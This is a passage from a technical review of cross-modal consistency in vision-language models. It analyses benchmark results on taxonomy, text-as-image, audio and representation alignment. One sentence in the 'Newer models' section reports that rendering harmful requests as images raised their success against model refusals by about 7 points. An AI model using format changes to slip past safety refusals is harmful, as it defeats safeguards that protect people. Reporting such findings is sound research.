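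Xie and colleagues report model consistency, the share of images where a model's specific prediction belongs to the general category it predicts. They also report ground-truth consistency, the share where the specific prediction belongs to the true general category. CUB-200 is a set of bird photographs.

| | CUB-200, without semantic loss | CUB-200, with | ImageNet, without | ImageNet, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
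| Model consistency | 87.5% | 89.6% | 80.8% | 84.4% |
| Ground-truth consistency | 84.0% | 84.3% | 86.2% | 87.8% |

Only model consistency measures whether the model's specific and general predictions agree, since the other measure never uses the general classifier. With the semantic loss, the specific prediction implied the right general category for 87.8% of ImageNet images, while the general classifier was right for only 81.5%. So for at least 6.3% of images, about two-fifths of all disagreements, the two disagreed because the general classifier was wrong. Replacing that classifier with a lookup of each specific prediction's category would remove every disagreement and make the general answers more accurate.

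### A different hierarchy is not a contradiction

*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) derives general concepts from specific ones by adding up a classifier's probabilities along a human-defined hierarchy of concepts. The probability of "flower", for example, is the sum of those for "rose", "tulip" and the other flowers. The paper then measures how much of the classifier's uncertainty disappears one level up the hierarchy.

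Suppose a classifier divides its probability 60/20/20 between three classes, which gives an entropy of 1.37 bits. If all three are kinds of tree, the entropy falls to zero at the more general level of "tree". If they are "shark", "whale" and "dolphin", the more general level has 60% on "fish" and 40% on "aquatic mammal", and 0.97 bits remain. If the classes belong to three different groups, all 1.37 bits remain.

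Boggust and colleagues applied this to a small network that sorts tiny photographs into the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset. For photographs of people, grouping classes such as "boy" and "woman" under "people" removed 74% of the network's uncertainty. But the network was confident in a single class or group in only 18% of its mistakes. In about half, it spread its probability over at least four separate concepts.

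Comparing a network's predictions with a human hierarchy can show that its categories differ from ours, but not that it contradicts itself. The probability of "fish" includes that of "shark", so it can never be lower. A network that confuses sharks with whales may group animals by shape, and its group of large grey sea animals would contain every shark, just as "fish" does. It would contradict itself only if it detected a shark but not its own broader group. The human hierarchy isn't always a good standard either, since CIFAR-100 divides vehicles into two largely arbitrary groups.

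### Right species, wrong family

Vision-language models answer each question about an image separately, so their answers can contradict each other. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, tested this with about a million four-choice questions. For each image, they asked about every level of a hierarchy, such as order, family, genus and species, with wrong options that resembled the image. They report how often a model got the most specific level right and how often it got every level right. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of correct answers at the most specific level for which the model also got every broader level right.

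| Images | Model | Specific level right | Every level right | Full path right, given the specific level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.0% | 32.8% | 60% |
| Plants | GPT-4o | 63.0% | 35.5% | 56% |
| Plants | BioCLIP 2 | 95.3% | 37.9% | 40% |
| Birds | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.0% | 66.4% | 88% |
| Birds | GPT-4o | 87.3% | 82.0% | 94% |
| Artefacts | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85.6% | 21.1% | 25% |
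| Artefacts | GPT-4o | 86.1% | 27.6% | 32% |

Some of these apparent conflicts probably come from lucky guesses. If Qwen could identify 40% of the plant species and guessed the rest, it would get 40% + 60%/4 = 55% right, which matches its score. Over a quarter of its correct answers would then be lucky, and a lucky guess about the species doesn't conflict with a wrong answer about the family. Guessing can't explain the result for BioCLIP 2, a CLIP-style model for biological images, because it almost always picked the right species.

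The artefact results look worst but are the least reliable. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (Li, Zheng and Ling, 2026) left out the ImageNet questions because many had overlapping options. For a desktop computer, the options included "machine", "electronic device" and "electronic equipment", and only "machine" counted as correct. Tan and colleagues' results support this objection. When they replaced the picture with the object's correct name, GPT-4o got the full path right for 98.8% of birds but only 42.3% of artefacts.

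Li and colleagues provide cleaner evidence of a conflict. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write out a plant's full classification from its picture, without multiple-choice options. When the model got the species right, it still got another level wrong in 20.9% of cases. When they trained the model with the species name supplied, the error rate on the same cases was 0.5%. The full classification is therefore easy to produce from the species name, but the model didn't reliably make its other answers fit the species it named.

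One remedy is to have the model name the species first and then answer questions about the other levels with that name in its context. Combined with further training on plants, this raised the share of plants classified correctly at every level from 17.7% to 63.0%. Without the naming step, the share was 49.6%. However, the method can't correct a wrong species name, and it may make the other answers consistent with the mistake.

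### Where does the taxonomy get lost?

Tan and colleagues trace the problem to the language part of open models. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, linear probes on the image representations were more accurate and more consistent than the model's answers. The probes worked about equally well just after the image encoder and at the last layer, so the visual information was still present there. But when the researchers supplied the correct species name instead of a picture, the language part got the full taxonomic path right for only 64% of plants and 64% of birds.

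It is less clear whether the language part lacks the taxonomy or fails to use it. Tan and colleagues write that it lacks the knowledge, yet their probes recovered nearly perfect taxonomic paths from its deeper layers when the input was only a species name. The probes learned from labelled examples, so they could have memorised which species belongs to which family, unless the test species were new to them. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, give some support to the idea that the language part fails to use what it knows. They found that versions of language models that had also learned from images often did better than the text-only versions on text questions that required taxonomy, although the two groups' taxonomic knowledge hardly differed.

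Tan and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on their plant questions. The share of plants with every level right rose by 20.7 percentage points in text but only 11.7 with pictures. They take this difference as further evidence that language is the bottleneck, but the picture score can't exceed the model's accuracy on species. Among plants whose species the model identified correctly, the share with every level right rose from 42% to 62%, almost the same gain as in text. These similar gains fit a shared cause in the language part of the model, but the gap between the raw gains is not further evidence for it.

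GPT-4o's errors need another explanation, because it scored almost perfectly on the bird and animal taxonomies in text. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusion to open models. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) attributes failures to recognise specific categories to a combination of causes, including poor visual separation, weak links between images and category names, and uneven knowledge of rare categories. Repairing the representations directly has helped only a little so far. In *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026), He, Tan and Peng trained two small models to match their internal representations of images and answers to those of a biology model. Adding this to reinforcement learning raised the share of plants classified correctly at every level from 9.2% to 12.8%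 in one model and from 17.9% to 19.5% in the other.

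## How often do answers change when the same content arrives as text, image or sound?

How often answers change depends heavily on the model. When researchers gave 15 models the same questions as text, as an image and as a mixture of both, the most consistent model gave the same answer in all three formats about 91% of the time, and the least consistent about 7%. Some of the changes may have little to do with modality, because the test had no baseline for how often a model's answers change when the format stays the same. The strongest models tested in 2026 lose little accuracy when text is shown as a picture of text. They lose more when pictures of objects replace words, but that also changes the content slightly.

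### One question, three formats

Cross-modal inconsistency means that a model gives different answers when the same content arrives in different modalities. Keeping the content the same is difficult. A photograph of a zebra shows grass and weather that the word "zebra" leaves out, so different answers to the two may both be reasonable.

Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, avoid this problem by turning text into pictures of text. Their benchmark, REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests), presents each question as text, as an image of that text, and in a mixed format, such as the question as an image and the answer options as text. Most questions come from three text benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM-Symbolic (mathematical word problems). In every format, the prompt includes an instruction to reason step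 by step.

A model may answer incorrectly because it misreads the text in an image. To account for this, each model also transcribed every image in a separate run, and the main results count only questions where it got every letter and digit right. This filter changed consistency by at most 1.6 percentage points for any model and left GPT-5-mini's at 90.7%. Misreading therefore seems to explain little of the inconsistency, though a model that transcribes perfectly on request may read less accurately while also solving a problem.

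The benchmark questions may also have appeared as text in the models' training data, which would favour text. Van Sprang and colleagues therefore generated 150 new puzzles, called SoEBench. Each puzzle uses three to five letters that stand for whole numbers from 1 to 9. It gives equations such as 2A + B = 15 and asks for the value of a final expression. The puzzles use so few symbols that nearly all the models transcribed them almost perfectly.

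### Three measures on five questions

REST has three measures:

render-equivalence rate (RER) = questions with the same answer in every format / all questions

cross-modality failure rate (CFR) = questions right in some formats but not all / questions right in at least one format

max modal coverage (MMC) = questions right in at least one format / all questions

Here is an invented example with five questions:

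| Question | Correct answer | Text | Image | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | B |
| 3 | C | C | D | C |
| 4 | D | D | A | B |
| 5 | B | C | C | C |

The answers match on questions 1, 2 and 5, so the RER is 3/5, or 60%. The model is right at least once on questions 1 to 4, so the MMC is 80%. It is also wrong at least once on two of those four, so the CFR is 50%.

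Question 5 counts as consistent although every answer is wrong. That is reasonable in a measure of conflict, since the model did not contradict itself, but it means that a high RER is not a sign of ability. The three measures together show how much of the agreement is of this kind:

matching wrong answers = RER − MMC × (1 − CFR) = 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2

On MMLU, the same calculation gives about 5% for GPT-5-mini, out of an RER of 85.8%. For DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny on the word problems, it gives 20.1% out of 20.3%, so when this model's answers matched across formats, they were nearly always wrong. The model may have repeated an example from the prompt, as it did when transcribing the puzzles.

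MMC has a similar weakness on multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses among four options, independently in each of three formats, will be right at least once 58% of the time.

### Results for the 15 models

The first two columns of figures average over the four sets of questions. All the figures are percentages for correctly transcribed questions.

| Model | RER | CFR | MMLU, text | MMLU, image | Word problems, text | Word problems, image |
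|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7 | 8.7 | 89.3 | 87.8 | 95.1 | 94.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3 | 8.9 | 90.1 | 85.1 | 95.6 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7 | 13.6 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 93.6 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 26.0 | 84.4 | 77.0 | 91.4 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3 | 40.3 | 81.6 | 78.4 | 79.4 | 50.5 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 82.3 | 47.0 | 31.4 | 76.5 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6 | 98.0 | 29.5 | 25.3 | 15.5 | 0.7 |

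Accuracy alone can hide a lot of inconsistency. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was almost equally accurate on MMLU in text and images, but its answers differed across the three formats on about 17% of the questions. Phi-4 solved 86% of the word problems in at least one format but only 37% in all three.

Larger models were not reliably more consistent. InternVL3's score rose only from 78.4% at 14 billion parameters to 80.8% at 78 billion, and Qwen2.5-VL scored slightly lower at 72 billion than at 32 billion.

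On the three existing benchmarks, most models did best with text. Van Sprang and colleagues conclude from the new puzzles that this advantage is inherent and does not come from familiar questions, but the puzzle results are mixed. Six of the 15 models solved more puzzles as images than as text, including InternVL3-2B, which solved 33.3% as images and 14.0% as text. Several of the other differences amount to one or two puzzles. Gemma-3-4B still did clearly better with text, solving 75.2% as text and 57.4% as images, so familiarity can't fully explain the text advantage.

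### How much of this is ordinary instability?

If a model's answers in the three formats were statistically independent, they would still sometimes match. For Phi-4 on MMLU, with accuracies of 47.0%, 44.2% and 31.4% and wrong answers spread evenly over three options, the expected RER is

0.470 × 0.442 × 0.314 + 3 × (0.530/3) × (0.558/3) × (0.686/3) ≈ 0.088

The measured RER was also 8.8%, so Phi-4's answers in different formats matched no more often than unrelated answers of the same accuracy would. For GPT-5-mini, the same calculation gives 68%, well below its measured 85.8%.

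Neither comparison isolates the effect of modality. Phi-4 may answer these questions almost at random even within one format, and GPT-5-mini's answers may match partly because the same questions are easy in every format. Isolating the effect requires knowing how often a model gives matching answers when the modality stays the same. If GPT-5-mini gave matching answers to three text versions of a question 92% of the time, modality would account for very little of the inconsistency reflected in its RER of 90.7%. If it did so 99% of the time, modality would account for most of that inconsistency.

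Van Sprang and colleagues have no such baseline. They ran each question once per format and set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to 0 where possible (GPT-5-mini did not allow this). Even at temperature 0, a small change in wording can alter a long calculation, so a baseline would need harmless changes to the text as well as repeats of the identical prompt.

The lack of a baseline matters more for REST+, a harder version that uses 1,085 MMLU questions. It renders each question as ten images, nine covering every combination of three fonts and three resolutions and one with coloured text. The RER now requires the answers to match across all the versions, so adding variants lowers the score even if no single variant is especially difficult. If each image independently had a 97% chance of producing the same answer as the text, the RER would be 97% with one image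 but 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, with ten.

GPT-5-mini had an RER of 67.6% across all the variants, but between 75.1% and 84.0% at any one resolution. The most consistent model, InternVL3-14B, reached 72.1%. Scores on REST and REST+ are also not directly comparable because REST includes mathematics. The mathematics lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's REST score to 54.3%, below its 63.8% on REST+. On the MMLU part of REST alone, it scored 74.9%.

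### Resolution, colour and font

Low resolution reduces consistency mostly when models can no longer read the text. At 50 dots per inch, Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed only 57% of the images perfectly, and its RER was 53.6%, compared with 76.3% at 200 dots per inch. Among the images it could read, its RER was 78.5% at 50 dots per inch and 76.8% at 200, so misreading explains the whole drop. But on images they had read correctly, GPT-5-mini became more consistent at higher resolutions and Gemma-3-12B became less consistent.

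Text colour seems to affect accuracy. Every model was more accurate with at least one of six text colours than with black, and red did better than black in 13 of the 15 models. But the researchers assigned the colours to questions in rotation, so each colour appeared on only about 180 questions, while the figure for black covers all 1,085. With so few questions, chance typically shifts a score by about three points, and the best of six colours will usually look better than it is. The models also all saw red text on the same questions, so red may have done better in most of them because those questions were easier.

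The three fonts made little difference in REST+. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Reading, Not Thinking* that the font could change accuracy by up to 38 percentage points, with a handwriting font causing the largest losses. They suggest that the results differ because they measured accuracy and van Sprang and colleagues measured consistency. But van Sprang and colleagues also reported accuracy by font, and it varied by at most about two points for most models. It seems more likely that the handwriting font was more unusual than any in REST+, or that the effect depends on the models and tasks.

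### Does transcribing the image first help?

If a model can read an image but answers worse than it would with text, having it write out the text first might help. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried this on an earlier generation of models in *Omni×R*. They turned 1,400 difficult exam questions into images, speech and videos that showed the text one word at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

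| Model | Text | Image | Speech | Video | Image, transcribed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.5 | 57.3 | 56.6 | 36.3 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 69.9 | 36.3 | 53.9 | 15.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 60.1 | – | 53.1 | 66.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 77.7 | 26.9 | – | – | 62.6 |

Transcription recovered most of the accuracy lost on images. On 100 questions from real educational videos, however, it left Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on images unchanged at 65% and lowered its accuracy on audio from 64% to 51%.

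In REST, transcribing first had no consistent effect. GPT-5-mini gained about one point on each set of questions. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained 10 points on the puzzles but lost 3.5 on MMLU, and InternVL3-2B fell from 33.3% to 9.3% on the puzzles.

Sun and colleagues suggest that transcription sometimes helps so much because models skip intermediate steps when they answer from images. Most of their seven models wrote responses to images that were 8.6 to 85 times shorter than their responses to text. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of a set of word problems as text but only 30.7% as images. When it transcribed the image and then received the transcription as a new text question, it solved 94.8%. The model could evidently read and solve the problems, but did not work through them when they arrived as images. REST's request for step-by-step reasoning in every format may have prevented some failures of this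 kind.

The explanation does not cover every model. GPT-5.2 solved 96.5% of the same problems directly from images, but only 68.2% after transcribing them first.

### Consistency and similar representations

Van Sprang and colleagues also looked for a link between consistent answers and internal representations in the open models. They gave each model 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, the photographs' labels as text, and pictures of the written labels. At every layer, they averaged the activations over the image or text tokens and compared the averages by cosine similarity. A photograph counted as matched if its own label was the closest label. Models that matched more photographs at their best layer tended to have a higher RER, and the same was true for pictures of written labels.

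The paper suggests that this correlation arises because answers become inconsistent when text and images occupy different regions of the model's internal space. But a correlation across models does not show causation. The comparison includes at most 11 models, which differ in size, training data and image encoder, and any of these differences could improve both the representations and the answers. The RER also rises with scores on MMMU, a general test of understanding images and text, as one would expect if overall ability raised both.

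Van Sprang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established whether similar representations cause a higher RER, and propose making a model's representations more similar and checking whether its RER rises. Comparing questions within one model would also help, since its size and training would stay the same. Even a good correlation there might not show whether the relevant parts of the representations match. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) argues that comparing whole representations fails to separate the parts that carry the answer from the rest.

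### When the notation changes too

Reading a picture of text is a narrow test of vision. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses subjects that have one standard notation for text and another for images. A chess position can be a string of letters and numbers or a picture of a board, a molecule can be a line of symbols or a structural diagram, music can be letters or notes on a staff, and a network of connected points can be a table of ones and zeros or a drawing. The benchmark has 3,200 questions with four options each.

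Across 21 models, the answers to the text and image versions agreed between 28.7% and 63.0% of the time. GPT-5-mini had the highest agreement. Tang and colleagues, unlike van Sprang and colleagues, compare agreement with what chance would produce. If a model is right with probability p in each modality and its answers are otherwise independent, the expected agreement is

p² + (1 − p)²/3

because it can be right twice or choose the same one of three wrong options twice. GPT-5-mini was 78.7% accurate with text and 65.3% with images, for which the corresponding figure is 53.9%. Its actual 63.0% is only about a quarter of the way from there to 86.6%, the highest agreement possible with those accuracies. Even this excess may come from questions that are easy in both notations.

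Low agreement here need not mean that a model has conflicting concepts of a molecule or a chess position, because two notations can contain the same information and still differ in difficulty. GPT-5 was 80.6% accurate on music written in letters but 34.3% on staff notation, while in chess it did slightly better with pictures. Claude Opus 4.1 answered 97.4% of the questions about networks correctly from tables and 39.4% from drawings. Some models reported connections that did not exist when the boundary between two image patches fell near a crossing of lines, which is a failure of perception. Tang and colleagues reply that a capable model should learn to translate one notation into the other, as a chemist can sketch a molecule from its formula.

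Van Sprang and colleagues ran a smaller chess test with photographs, drawn boards and text. GPT-5-mini answered 96.4% of yes-or-no questions correctly from text, 94.0% from drawings and only 61.5% from photographs. Its reported RER of 77.5% can't be based on the same set of questions, because the model could be right in all three formats on at most 61.5% of them and wrong in all three on at most 3.6%, a total of 65.1%. The RER presumably covers only positions the model had shown it could recognise.

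### Sound

*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds audio. Each of its 10,220 items appears in six versions, with the question in one modality and the four options in another. For example, a model might receive a recording of a dog barking and choose among four pictures, or receive a picture of the dog and choose among four sounds.

| Question | Options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
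| Vision | Text | 88.6% | 95.6% |
| Text | Vision | 79.8% | 91.8% |
| Audio | Text | 71.0% | 92.4% |
| Text | Audio | 64.4% | 91.1% |
| Vision | Audio | 60.8% | 86.4% |
| Audio | Vision | 58.9% | 91.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of the models tested. Replacing text with audio lowered its accuracy by 27.8 points when the question was visual and by 20.9 points when the options were visual. Wang and colleagues add these two losses, so their reported gap of 49 points is about twice the typical loss.

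These differences in accuracy give only a lower limit on how many answers changed. Gemini scored 88.6% on the best version and 58.9% on the worst, so it must have been right on the best and wrong on the worst for at least 29.7% of the items. For humans, the same limit is 9.2%. The true shares could be much higher, because items that changed from right to wrong are offset in the averages by items that changed from wrong to right.

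Many of the changes are probably failures to recognise a sound. The text "dog barking" gives the model a label that it would have to work out from a recording, so the two are equivalent only if the model recognises the sound. A clearer conflict occurred when Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a recording of a didgeridoo and chose the right word but not the right picture. It had identified the instrument, so the error didn't come from failing to recognise the sound.

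Spoken questions keep the content closer to the text. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) found lower accuracy with speech than with matching text in all four models it tested, but most of the difference came from one task, "web of lies", in which the model has to track which people tell the truth. *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that two models performed at chance level when they heard these puzzles, although one of them solved 91.6% as text. Without this task, that model's overall gap shrank from 13.1 to 3.9 points, and the other model did slightly better with speech than with text.

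Training and newer models have narrowed the gap between audio and text. After the training in *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni reached 76.8% with audio and 78.6% with text. In *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash did almost as well with recordings as with exact transcripts when finding answers in a passage.

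### Newer models

Newer models have overtaken those tested in REST. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's scores fell only slightly when text was turned into an image, from 92.3% to 90.9% on MMLU and from 96.3% to 95.5% on ARC. On questions about scientific articles, the model did much better with images of the original pages (77.3%) than with extracted text (51.9%). Real pages may resemble its training data more than black text on a white canvas does.

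*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words such as "cards" and "gas tank" in MMLU questions with pictures of those things and tested 42 models, including versions of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6. All lost accuracy, from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. The average loss was 10.1 points for reasoning models and 25.5 for the others. Hua and colleagues call this loss the modality gap, a term that more often refers to the separation between text and image representations. Pictures of the written words caused much smaller losses, so most of the difficulty came from recognising what the pictures showed.

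Some of the pictures were probably ambiguous. Two people who had to choose each picture's intended concept from four options were right for 92.0% and 89.2% of the pictures. Each question contains 4.58 pictures on average, so if errors were independent, a person would misinterpret at least one picture in about 32% to 41% of the questions. Some of these misinterpretations would not change the answer, but they could easily account for a loss of 4.2 points.

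Hua and colleagues also compared their results with SEAM's for the eight models tested in both studies. Accuracy on the two benchmarks correlated strongly, but the difference in accuracy between text and images did not (r = −0.03). Eight models is a small sample, but this suggests that a model's cross-modal inconsistency on one kind of content does not predict its inconsistency on another.

Images can influence the answer more than text does. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models a passage that contradicted the models' earlier answers from memory, either as text or as an image of the same text. They counted a model as following the passage only if it did so in all three runs, which makes a lucky match less likely but does not show how often the runs disagreed. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the image 2.5 times as often as the text, and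 GPT-5.4 about 1.4 times as often. On the other dataset, both models had a weaker preference for the image, and GPT-4o's preference reversed.

When a text and an image contradicted both each other and the model's memory, the order in which they appeared often determined which one the model followed. On the first dataset, eight of the 13 models switched their overall preference between text and image when the order changed. Format also affected refusals. Presenting harmful requests as images raised their success rate by an average of 7 percentage points.

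## Do words and pictures of the same thing meet inside the model?

In models that accept both words and pictures, the representations of the same thing become partly similar. A picture's activations grow more like those of matching words in later layers, and researchers can use a vector taken from a word to change a model's answer about what a picture shows. But pictures and words each keep much of their own fine structure, and in some models the similarity appears in layers too late to help much with the answer. In three models, copying late image activations back into earlier layers recovers, on average, about a third of the accuracy lost when a task is presented as a picture, though the share ranges from 5% to 90% across tasks and models.

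### How a picture enters a language model

Vision-language models usually have three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes a vector for each patch. An adapter then converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for words. In the simplest case, the adapter is a single linear step,

t = Wx + b

where x is the patch's vector, W is a matrix, b is a constant vector and t is the resulting image token. The language model receives the image tokens and the text tokens as one sequence and processes both with the same layers. The adapter doesn't have to place a patch of zebra near the word "zebra". It only has to produce something that later layers can use.

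In most of these models, each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so if the picture comes before the question, the model processes the picture without any information about the question.

CLIP, by contrast, has separate image and text encoders that never exchange information. Only their final vectors lie in a shared space, where researchers compare them by cosine similarity. Much of the research on whether words and pictures converge instead studies pairs of vision and language models that were trained separately. A mismatch between two such models is not an inconsistency within either one, but comparing them shows how similar representations become without joint training.

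### The case for a shared space

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that a language model maps different kinds of input into one shared space in its middle layers, works on them there, and converts the result into output near the end. The name comes from a theory of the brain in which one region combines information from the separate senses. Their basic test is whether a picture lies closer to its own caption than to an unrelated one:

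cos(picture, own caption) > cos(picture, other caption)

In LLaVA and Chameleon, two open vision-language models, this held on average for 1,000 captioned photographs, although neither was trained directly for that similarity. Wu and colleagues also gave LLaVA pictures of a single colour and applied the logit lens to the image tokens. In some middle layers, the correct colour word ranked first in the whole vocabulary for more than 20% of the tokens. That is far above chance, but most tokens were still closest to some other word.

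To test whether Chameleon uses this space, they gave it pictures with two colours and replaced the activations for one colour with a vector made from colour words. They report that this reliably changed the output as intended. The second colour served as a control, because a general push towards the new word would have affected the answers for both colours.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that text and image models should converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they were trained separately. They compare text and images to the shadows in Plato's cave, because both are projections of the same world, according to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026).

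Separate models don't share coordinates, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each model represents as similar. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar pictures and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to the picture's own. The score is the average share of the ten that appear on both lists, matching each picture to its caption. An average of three matches gives a score of 0.3, and chance gives about 0.01.

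Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean*, computed this score for every pair of layers in two such models. Agreement appeared mainly in later layers and peaked at 0.143 with Wikipedia captions, compared with 0.538 between two vision models. With more informative captions, the best pairs of vision and language models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP's two encoders. So training two encoders to match pictures to captions doesn't guarantee that their neighbourhoods will be similar.

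### Coarse agreement, fine disagreement

In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue that 1,024 pictures are too few to test the hypothesis. In such a small collection, a photograph of a car may have only a handful of other cars as possible neighbours, so both models pick the same ones. When they searched 15 million pictures instead, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more candidates, the models can pick different neighbours without either being wrong. For example, the vision model might pick cars seen from the same angle, while the language model picks captions that name the same make.

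Larger collections did not have this effect on pairs of models from the same modality, whose scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between vision and language models also held steady when the neighbourhood was always 1% of the collection. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

On ImageNet, Koepke and colleagues correlated the two models' distances between pictures. The correlation was 0.75 when they used only the three strongest directions of variation in each model, and fell to 0.55 when they used all directions. Within a single ImageNet class, where only fine distinctions remain, agreement between vision and language reached 77% to 85% of the level between two vision models, compared with 51% to 58% across all pictures. This fits their account less well, because if fine distinctions were the main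 source of disagreement, one would expect agreement to be lower within a class.

Researchers also dispute whether agreement with vision models increases as language models get stronger. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement levels off in recent models. Herbst and colleagues found that it still rises when the captions are accurate and informative, with a correlation of 0.66 between agreement and scores on the MMLU exam questions. But they again used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so their result concerns the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues already accept.

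Agreement between text and vision models may depend on the training objective as well as on model size. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained models can arrive at the same representation up to a rotation. The proof assumes that both modalities depict the same world and that the examples paired in training link the same states of that world. Training models to predict the next word produces this agreement much less efficiently. A 109-million-parameter text encoder trained with the paper's preferred objective agreed with vision models better than language models 660 times its size did.

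### Why CLIP keeps pictures and captions apart

The modality gap is the main evidence that words and pictures remain apart even in a space meant for both. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy completely separate regions. All the vectors have length 1, yet the average image vector and the average text vector are 0.82 apart.

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to how the encoders are initialised and how they are trained. Even before training, a network's vectors tend to fill only a narrow cone of the space. In an untrained ResNet, the vectors for pairs of images had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Each random initialisation produces a different cone, so two encoders start with their vectors in different regions. A gap appeared even when two differently initialised networks received the same data, so it doesn't require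 two modalities.

Training then does little to bring the cones together. CLIP's objective for an image with vector x and captions y₁ to y_N, of which y₁ is the right one, is

loss = −log [exp(x·y₁/τ) / Σ_j exp(x·y_j/τ)]

where τ, the temperature, ends up at 0.01. Suppose there are two captions, with cosine similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 to the image. Dividing by 0.01 gives 30 and 20, so the right caption receives a probability of about 99.995%. The loss is almost zero although 0.30 is a long way from 1. Raising both similarities by the same amount wouldn't change the loss at all.

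When Liang and colleagues narrowed the gap by shifting CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other, the loss rose. This increase gradually disappeared as they raised the temperature. In a small simulation, it also disappeared when they removed pairs in which an image lay closer to the wrong caption, so hard or mislabelled examples may help maintain the gap.

To separate the two causes, they trained one model from an ordinary start and another whose vectors they had first brought together:

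| Starting state | Gap before training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Vectors brought together | 0.04 | 0.75 |

Training alone thus produced a gap more than half as large as the ordinary one. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) also finds that a gap emerges without an initial one, and concludes that the cones cannot be the main cause. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and proposes the name "contrastive gap", after contrastive training. These objections seem right that training alone can produce a gap, but in Liang and colleagues' experiment the starting state still strongly affected its size. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including insufficient training and biased information in the training data.

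A gap of this kind need not make a model contradict itself. Suppose it adds the same vector g to every caption's vector. An image x then has a score of

x·(y + g) = x·y + x·g

with each caption y. The last term is the same for every caption, so the same caption wins. A probe that learned its cut-off from text is more vulnerable, because a constant shift can miscalibrate it for pictures, much like the small language model that answered "yes" to every logic question.

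Changing the gap has mixed effects. Liang and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 56.5% by narrowing the gap, and on a set of everyday objects from 90.1% to 90.8% by widening it.

### How both can be true

Representations can pass the shared-space test and still show a modality gap, because the two involve different comparisons. Suppose a picture of a zebra has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with its own caption and 0.15 with other captions, while any two captions have a similarity of about 0.6. The picture passes Wu and colleagues' test because its own caption is the closest. There is also a modality gap, because every caption is closer to the other captions than to the picture.

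Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared Llama-3.1-8B, which takes only text, with the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-2B. The geometry of the two models' activations showed no detectable similarity, with a correlation of 0.07, below the 0.12 needed to rule out chance. They then used the Jacobian lens to find, for each word, the direction at a given layer that most increases Llama's tendency to produce that word. The geometry of these word directions did correlate with the image encoder's geometry, at 0.33.

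The match was close enough for one model's directions to work in the other. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between the two sets of directions on 1,446 words and applied it to other words. They took Llama's direction from "dog" to "elephant", rotated it, and added it to the image patches of one dog in a picture of two dogs. Qwen3-VL's answers then described an elephant in that half of the picture only. Across four language models and 24 pairs of objects, this worked in 92% of tests, compared with 0% for a rotation fitted on shuffled words.

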